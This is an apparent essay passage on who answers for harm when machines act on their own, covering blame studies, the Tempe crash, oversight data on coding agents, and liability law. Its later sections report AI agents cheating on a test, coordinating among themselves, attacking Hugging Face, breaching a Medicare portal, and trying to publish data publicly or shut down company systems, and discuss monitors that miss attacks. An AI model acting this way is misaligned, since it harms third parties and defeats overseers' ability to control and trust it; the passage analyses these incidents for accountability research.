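The difference was also small, at under 4 points, in a study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and five. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, found no reliable difference in such dilemmas. That version analysed 586 participants for this study, while the published one analysed 389 and used a simpler statistical model. The tendency to blame the human more is therefore fairly well supported for crashes where both human and machine have plainly made a mistake,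 but it may be slight among the general public.

These results count against the idea that a person can easily escape blame by pointing at the machine. The manufacturer is more likely to escape it. Awad and Levine warn that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers when a human driver was also at fault. The ratings for "the machine" combined blame for the car with blame for the company that made it, and Awad and Levine add that nobody knows what participants meant by blaming a machine. Some may have thought the company deserved punishment, while others may have blamed the car only as one might blame a forest fire for destroying a house.

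### When the machine does more of the work

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) varied how much of a legal decision an AI system made. Each of their 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read one of three versions of a story in which a human reviewer and an AI system gave too little weight to mitigating information and reached a bad decision.

In the version with the least AI, the system only found and organised documents. In the middle version, it recommended a decision that the reviewer could check and reject. In the version with the most AI, it did nearly all the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. On a seven-point scale, the reviewer's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while the AI system's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76.

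In the stories, the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene as the AI did more, so observers may have judged, quite reasonably, that someone with less control was less responsible. Liu and Li acknowledge that their design can't separate this explanation from the one that worries critics. They also had no record of why they left out 18 of the 318 people they first considered, and no evidence that they had registered their plans in advance.

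The same explanation may reconcile their results with those on cars. The backup driver in Awad and Levine's study could have prevented the death by steering into the next lane, while the reviewer in Liu and Li's had only a small part in the decision. In both cases, observers seem to have considered what the person could have done, which philosophers also consider under the control condition for blame.

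Liu and Li asked only how responsible the reviewer and the AI system were, so participants could not assign responsibility to the company that built the system. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 plan for an experiment asking Romanian adults about facial surgery, includes the developer. The researchers expect participants to hold the surgeon less responsible and the developer more responsible as the AI becomes more autonomous, but they have not yet reported results.

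### Whether "the agent decided" shifts blame

The European Group on Ethics objected to calling machines autonomous partly because of what the word might lead people to believe. Cheong and colleagues ask more narrowly whether phrases such as "the agent decided" shift perceived responsibility away from the firms that sell or use AI agents. They list this as an open question for software teams and suggest testing it with short stories like those in the crash studies.

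Two experiments have come close to testing this. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous cure, which put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the story gave more prominence to the company that created it.

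Among the 122 students whose answers the researchers analysed, the average responsibility rating for the company was 72 out of 100 after the agent wording and 69 after the tool wording. The difference was small, and the researchers had predicted the opposite. When they took account of the students' experience with AI in a statistical model, they found that the agent wording lowered the company's rating and, among students with little experience of AI, raised the AI's rating. This is weak evidence, because the results appeared only after that adjustment and the group was small. The two versions also differed in more than grammar, since only one called the advice an error.

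The other experiment concerned art. In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine-learning program for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, the French collective that had selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, whose published code the collective appears to have adapted, received none of it. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, told participants a similar story. Some read that an artist had used the program as a tool, while others read a version that described the program as an artist.

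The agent wording led participants to assign more responsibility to the program and to the technologist who had created the learning program, and less to the artist who used it. Participants divided prize money or fines in the same way.

If business software follows this pattern, saying that "the agent decided" to cancel the crane inspection would reduce the blame placed on the finance director and increase the blame placed on the developer. A study that measured only the total blame for companies could miss both effects, because they might cancel out. However, art is very different from a workplace accident, so Cheong and colleagues' question remains open.

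Cheong and colleagues ask whether a label naming an AI agent as co-author changes how carefully people review its code, and whether programmers who rely on such agents stop noticing ethical choices. For example, an agent that adds a feature to an app may also settle how long the app keeps customers' data, and the programmer who approves the code may not realise that there was anything to decide. This would be a different failure from the one Köbis and colleagues studied, since their participants could see that they had a chance to cheat. Cheong and colleagues recommend that teams record who approved each change, because "the agent decided" doesn't identify anyone who can answer for it, but they have not tested this advice with software teams.

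### Who deserves the blame

A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" had good reason to expect that the program would report too many sixes. She wanted the money and chose the setting that would produce it. Letting the program select which rolls to inflate doesn't excuse her, just as leaving the method open doesn't excuse a man who pays someone to "deal with" a rival. The results therefore support the critics' claim that delegation can make people behave less responsibly, but they don't show that people who delegate bear less responsibility for what happens.

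The studies of observers can't settle who deserves blame either, because most people may be wrong. If jurors let a carmaker off lightly because a human was also in the car, that doesn't make its faulty software more excusable. Observers' opinions matter more directly to Da Silva's account of responsibility gaps, which depends partly on people's firm intuitions. But in the crash and court stories, people or machines had plainly made mistakes, and the argument for such gaps is strongest when everyone has taken reasonable care. Researchers could test this harder case by asking people about the crane accident in which the director had tested her agent thoroughly and could not have known about the crack.

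### An experiment to decide between the predictions

*Owning what one did not make*, a 2026 paper on creative work with AI, states the critics' prediction in a testable form. Its hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that people who feel they had little influence over a work will feel less obliged to answer for it than people who feel they had more, even when both have the same knowledge, duties and power to approve it.

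To test this outside art, researchers could have participants pay a charity's invoices with real money through a helper. Some participants would write detailed rules for the helper, and others would give it only a general goal. Half of each group would have a human helper and half a machine. All participants could see the same record of payments and stop any payment before it went out. The researchers would arrange for the helper to make one costly mistake that a careful person would notice.

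They would then measure whether participants read the record, reported the mistake, or gave up some of their own pay to put it right, and how responsible they said they felt. The critics predict that participants would take these steps less often when a machine had more freedom to choose, while the defenders predict that they would take them just as often. Since defenders of limited autonomy want someone to be answerable from the start, the researchers should also tell half the participants in advance that they will have to explain every payment to the charity. If people neglected the machine's work only when they hadn't been told this, the charity could solve much of the problem by naming someone to answer for the payments.

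The experiment needs human helpers to show whether delegating to machines in particular makes people careless. If participants were just as careless with a human clerk who had the same freedom, the experiment would have found a weakness in how managers delegate that existed long before AI agents.

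## Whether people can supervise machines that act on their own

A doctor who approves an agent's dose changes and an accounts manager who reviews an agent's payments both watch a machine that is usually right and have to step in when it is wrong. Limited autonomy depends on people doing this well. If they can't, the doctor's approval does little to protect the patient.

### Why it is hard to watch a good machine

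People watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails, a problem researchers call automation complacency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews the research on this problem. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

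A more reliable machine can be safer even if its supervisor is less attentive. Suppose one invoice agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 payments, and its alert supervisor catches 80 of them. A better agent makes only ten errors in the same number of payments, and its bored supervisor catches two, so eight errors get through instead of twenty. But the second supervisor contributes very little, and a firm that counts on him to catch most errors overestimates its safety.

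Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. A doctor may approve a dose calculated for an eighty-kilo patient although the woman in the bed is obviously much lighter. A nurse may ignore a patient's laboured breathing because the monitor hasn't sounded an alarm. Unlike a complacent supervisor, both have the evidence in front of them but give it too little weight.

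Supervisors may also have too little time. Someone who looks up from another task has to see what is happening, work out what is wrong and choose what to do, while a car at 45 miles an hour covers 66 feet every second. A programmer supervising an AI agent usually has longer for each decision, but may have to make hundreds of them in a day.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Wheeler used the Uber crash in Tempe as an example of software that selected the right action but couldn't carry it out. The car also had a human supervisor, an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was travelling at about 45 miles an hour when Elaine Herzberg walked her bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

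The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
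| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its path and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in its path, can no longer steer round her, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
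| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as if she had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing the road outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to watch for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

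According to the NTSB, the software could brake hard in some cases, although Wheeler's account suggests that it couldn't. Uber feared false alarms, so it made the system wait one second before any emergency braking, without alerting the operator. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent about a third of the trip's driving time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not.

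If the operator had waited for the car's alert, she would have had a fifth of a second to react. But the investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. A supervisor may therefore have enough time to act if they watch the road rather than wait for the machine to report trouble.

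### What Uber had changed

About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. After introducing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The NTSB points out that a second person could have noticed a hazard and reminded the driver to pay attention. The driver also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

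Uber had also designed its system to switch off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes. Both companies thought the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed of impact to under ten miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

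Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. By the time of the crash, Uber had good evidence that some operators would stop watching the road, but it had not put the second person back.

### The nearest person to blame

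The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal blame.

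In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

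Vasquez fits this description only in part. She could have seen Herzberg by looking at the road, and she was breaking a company rule. The clerk whose screen showed only a supplier's name and the amount is a better example, because he couldn't have seen the thief's account number however carefully he looked. An operator who failed to see Herzberg while using the tablet, as the job required, would be another.

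The NTSB describes Vasquez's behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, and the two descriptions are compatible. A company that leaves people alone for hours with a car that nearly always drives well can predict that some will stop watching, even though each could have kept watching. Vasquez's fault therefore doesn't excuse Uber. Elish's idea is most useful here as a reason to ask who designed the operator's job.

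### How people supervise AI agents

Supervising an AI agent from a desk is rarely as urgent as supervising a car, but the agent may take many more separate actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models, including its programming agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

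New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, chose full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. On the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, they move from approver towards observer.

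The figures are consistent with this, but they don't show that experienced users catch more errors. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), but 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more help. The Decoder stressed that the increase was small, and even experienced users left about nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

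Human involvement also fell as the work became more complex. Among customers who built their own software on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The decline is worrying if complex tasks leave more room for serious mistakes, though only 0.8 per cent of all the actions appeared to be irreversible.

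An agent can do some of the supervising itself by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic notes that it may not stop at the right moments. These findings may not hold outside programming, because programmers can test an agent's work before they release it, while a lawyer or doctor may need as much skill to check an agent's answer as to produce one.

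### A test of human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that measured whether people catch errors. It reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone proves little, because most requests are probably safe. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them but not what the researchers were measuring.

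Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. For this kind of error, adding a human approver to the check would have made almost no difference, raising the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

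Anthropic sells the product and used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default for many users that month, so an independent team should repeat the experiment. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and someone protecting her own company's data might be more careful. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits the older research on automation.

Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work.

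### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The most serious failure of supervision so far occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to.

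Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who investigated the incident with METR, reports that the agents were helping one another cheat on the test and that this led to the attack (Greenblatt 2026, covering 7 to 13 July). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved.

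OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was a research prototype the company never intended to release, and existing safeguards failed. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an office agent would behave this way. But it shows that a leading developer could lose track of its agents for days, even during a test of dangerous abilities.

Other cases also came from tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, some as early as April. In September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

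Anthropic has also described cases from ordinary work in which its automated check stopped an agent in time. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. In another, it tried to shut down programs across about two thousand parts of the company's computer system, which would have interrupted the training of other models. Anthropic selected these examples and did not say how many similar actions the check missed.

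Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators from METR and Redwood do not think better security alone will prevent another such incident as agents become more capable. A person who approves actions one at a time would have particular trouble supervising a group of agents like OpenAI's, because a message that looks harmless by itself may be part of a plan shared by hundreds of agents.

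### What European law asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those that select job applicants or assess who should get credit. The people who oversee one must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it is working abnormally;
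- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it so that it stops safely.

How much human oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

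Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them when it came into force that July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Article 14 would probably not cover the finance director's agents. It might cover the hospital's agent from 2028, because software that proposes changes of dose can count as a medical device.

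Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. Uber's operators knew they had to watch the road, and Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which is more demanding than awareness of the bias. If a developer's own tests showed that overseers approved six out of seven dangerous actions, it would be hard to argue that they could oversee the system effectively, however well they understood the bias.

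Anthropic has argued that laws should not require a person to approve every action a system takes, because such a requirement creates work without necessarily making anyone safer. Article 14 doesn't require this approval for most systems, so the argument isn't an objection to it. A company could comply by giving overseers good information and a reliable way to stop the system.

### Which kinds of supervision work

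Automatic safeguards that don't depend on anyone's attention have the best evidence. In the Tempe case, the results of Volvo's simulations favoured its automatic brakes. Thatcham Research, a British group, supported this with a physical test in which it drove the same model of car at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. For AI agents, the best evidence is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

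Such safeguards also fail. Anthropic's automated check at first missed 12 per cent of the attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, and it missed 7 per cent after improvements. A safeguard is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the machine it checks. Volvo's brakes had their own radar and camera, but a check built on a language model may misunderstand an instruction in the same way as the agent. A firm could add a limit that doesn't depend on any model, such as the cap on the invoice agent's account.

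There is less evidence for measures that help people pay attention. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB thought the second person and the camera began to address the problem. But Uber also cut its top testing speed to 25 miles an hour and tested on a single one-mile loop, so we can't separate the effects of these changes using its later record.

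Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions looks promising. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out individual actions. They seem to think harder about plans, though some may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. A better test would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and measure how many people notice it.

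Requiring a person to approve every small action has the weakest support, but that doesn't rule out every use of human approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a company's customers depend on. A doctor who knows the patients and considers two proposed dose changes in a night is in a much better position to judge them than a tester is to judge her sixtieth command.

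The hospital can test how well its doctors catch the agent's mistakes. It could occasionally insert a wrong dose among the agent's proposals, after setting the drug pumps to refuse that dose, and count how many doctors approve it. If most did, the hospital would know that it was relying on the pumps rather than the doctors to stop wrong doses.

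## Whether law can settle who answers for the harm

A court can order a firm to pay an injured worker without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame. Some people therefore think responsibility gaps close once the law settles who must pay. Danaher thought this was true of compensation but not of retribution. Recent cases and statutes show how far the law settles who pays when a machine acts by itself, and how much of answering for the harm is covered by payment.

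### A chatbot's promise

In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and then applied for a partial refund. The airline refused because it did not give the reduction after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

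Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often attribute the first phrase to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of what the argument implied. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site.

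Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted all of this and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. The flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, so Rivers awarded Moffatt the extra $650.88 he had paid. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

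This was an easy case because the chatbot gave a wrong answer to a question the airline could expect, and the right answer was already on its website. The ruling also depends on a finding of carelessness, which makes it less useful to the worker hurt by the crane. In the harder version of that accident, where the finance director had taken reasonable care, a negligence claim based on her conduct would fail. Courts apply roughly the same test for negligence that philosophers apply before they blame someone, so negligence law leaves a gap in roughly the same cases.

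### Barring the excuse

California's legislators had Air Canada's argument in mind when they passed AB 316 (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Someone sued over harm from AI that they developed, modified or used may no longer argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). It covers the whole supply chain, from the developer of a model to the business that uses it (Mondaq, *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*).

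The defence was largely hypothetical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used it successfully. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) described the bill as codifying the "obvious" point that AI systems are tools and that a court therefore only has to decide which people or companies should answer for them.

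TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would create strict liability, or liability regardless of fault. It and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text deals with this by letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The person suing still has to prove every part of the claim.

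That clause weakens the law in the cases that worry philosophers most. The Assembly committee expected the bill to matter when an AI system did something its owner didn't want and no design choice explained. It quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that the system had acted unforeseeably. Under the final text, the finance director's firm could not argue that the agent postponed the crane visit by itself, but it would probably win by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger of postponing a visit listed as staff training.

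Under AB 316, a firm can't blame the machine in court, so it has to discuss its testing, its warnings and what it knew. Connecticut's new AI act similarly prevents employers from using AI as a defence against claims of discrimination, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026).

The Assembly committee also asked whether owners could be liable for an AI system's mistakes as employers are for their employees', which AB 316 does not settle. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's careless mistake at work, even if the employer was careful. If a human clerk had carelessly postponed the visit, the worker could have sued the firm on that basis. To apply the same rule to an AI system, courts would first have to decide whether a machine can be careless. The committee also wondered whether owners would claim that a rogue system had acted outside its duties.

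### Paying without fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) avoids some of these difficulties because the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain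 liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

This is close to a direct reply to Matthias, who thought it unjust to blame a manufacturer for what its lift controller had learned. The directive can make the manufacturer pay without blaming it. But it would not help his stranded executive, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a company's lost business. Moffatt couldn't have used it to recover his fare either.

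The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, but where it remains, some harm from unforeseeable behaviour could go uncompensated.

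Suppose the crane accident happened in the EU after the new rules applied. If the travel agent had cancelled a safety inspection because the flight was expensive, the worker's lawyer could plausibly argue that the software was defective. In the harder version, the firm's records listed the visit as training, so the agent did what a sensible clerk would have done, which is difficult to call a defect. The crane itself may be defective, in which case its manufacturer might have to pay. But if the crane was sound when it left the factory and cracked through use, the worker would get no compensation under the directive.

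Many countries would still compensate the worker through insurance for workplace injuries, which generally pays whether or not anyone was at fault. Such insurance is the best evidence that legislators can close a gap in compensation.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in court, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a business that merely uses an AI agent therefore depend mainly on national law.

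### A third of the blame

American juries can divide fault between a person and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

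McGee settled the claims against him, and the case against Tesla went to trial in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

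The jurors blamed the human more, as Awad and Levine's participants did, but they still held the manufacturer partly responsible. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged the car's operator and not Uber.

Punitive damages are the closest a civil court comes to blaming a company. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so a court could not award them if everyone had taken care. Dividing fault can also leave victims without full compensation. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the losses, so if McGee had been penniless and uninsured, the victims could not have recovered his two-thirds share from Tesla.

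### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was training and testing the model internally and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Agência Brasil's *Austrália* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then found a way to make the Medicare server run its commands.

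Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from emails and messages tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, so some reports put the breach on 18 June.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about four and five in the morning |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs |
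| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website had a weakness |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told, nine days after the email |

OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or login credentials. But Agência Brasil reports that the agent did consult credentials.

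Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his appearance before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to attend. Kwon said that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response was "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation for the delay, which was that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He told the committee that they had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

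Kwon gave an account of what had happened, which is accountability, and his apology and promises of reform were also valuable. KBC reports that after OpenAI began monitoring its training runs in real time, it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. But Australia depended on the company to report itself, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

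The delay leaves no responsibility gap. People at OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August and did not tell the agency for another four weeks, so they had the knowledge and control that blame requires. Responsibility for the breach itself is harder to judge. Nobody told the agent to enter the portal, and Kwon called what happened accidental. But the company had given the agent a research task without the safeguards its public models usually have, and even after the apology, it is unclear whether staff should have foreseen what such an agent might do.

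Liability played little part in this case. Damages compensate for losses, and a government may have few losses to prove when someone has read its statistics. Nobody has faced charges either. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has therefore ruled on whether the agent broke the law. Hacking offences usually require a person who intended to gain access, and there may have been no such person here.

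The Australian government now wants to change this. In November, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time. Another concerns a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a company would commit the offence if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the break-in.

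According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), a parliamentary committee had gone further in October, recommending that leading AI companies have independent experts inside them to report incidents, so that the public would not have to rely on a company's own account. The government has been less open about its own part, publishing the rapid review's recommendations but not its findings.

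### Machines as legal persons

Another proposal is to have the machine itself pay. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of treating robots as "electronic persons" that would compensate for the damage they caused, alongside other options such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it.

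Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, notes that companies and foundations are legal persons although they have no consciousness, because it is useful for them to own property, sign contracts and be sued. He separates legal agency, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, from moral status, which concerns what others owe a being for its own sake. A company has only legal agency, while a dog may have moral status even though most countries give it no legal agency. A legislature could therefore give an AI system a few legal powers without deciding whether it feels anything.

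Brensing, who works with the AGI Rights Project, proposes that an AI system run an operating company with a fixed purpose. A holding company above it, controlled by people, would be ultimately liable. The arrangement would be reversible. He says a pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development.

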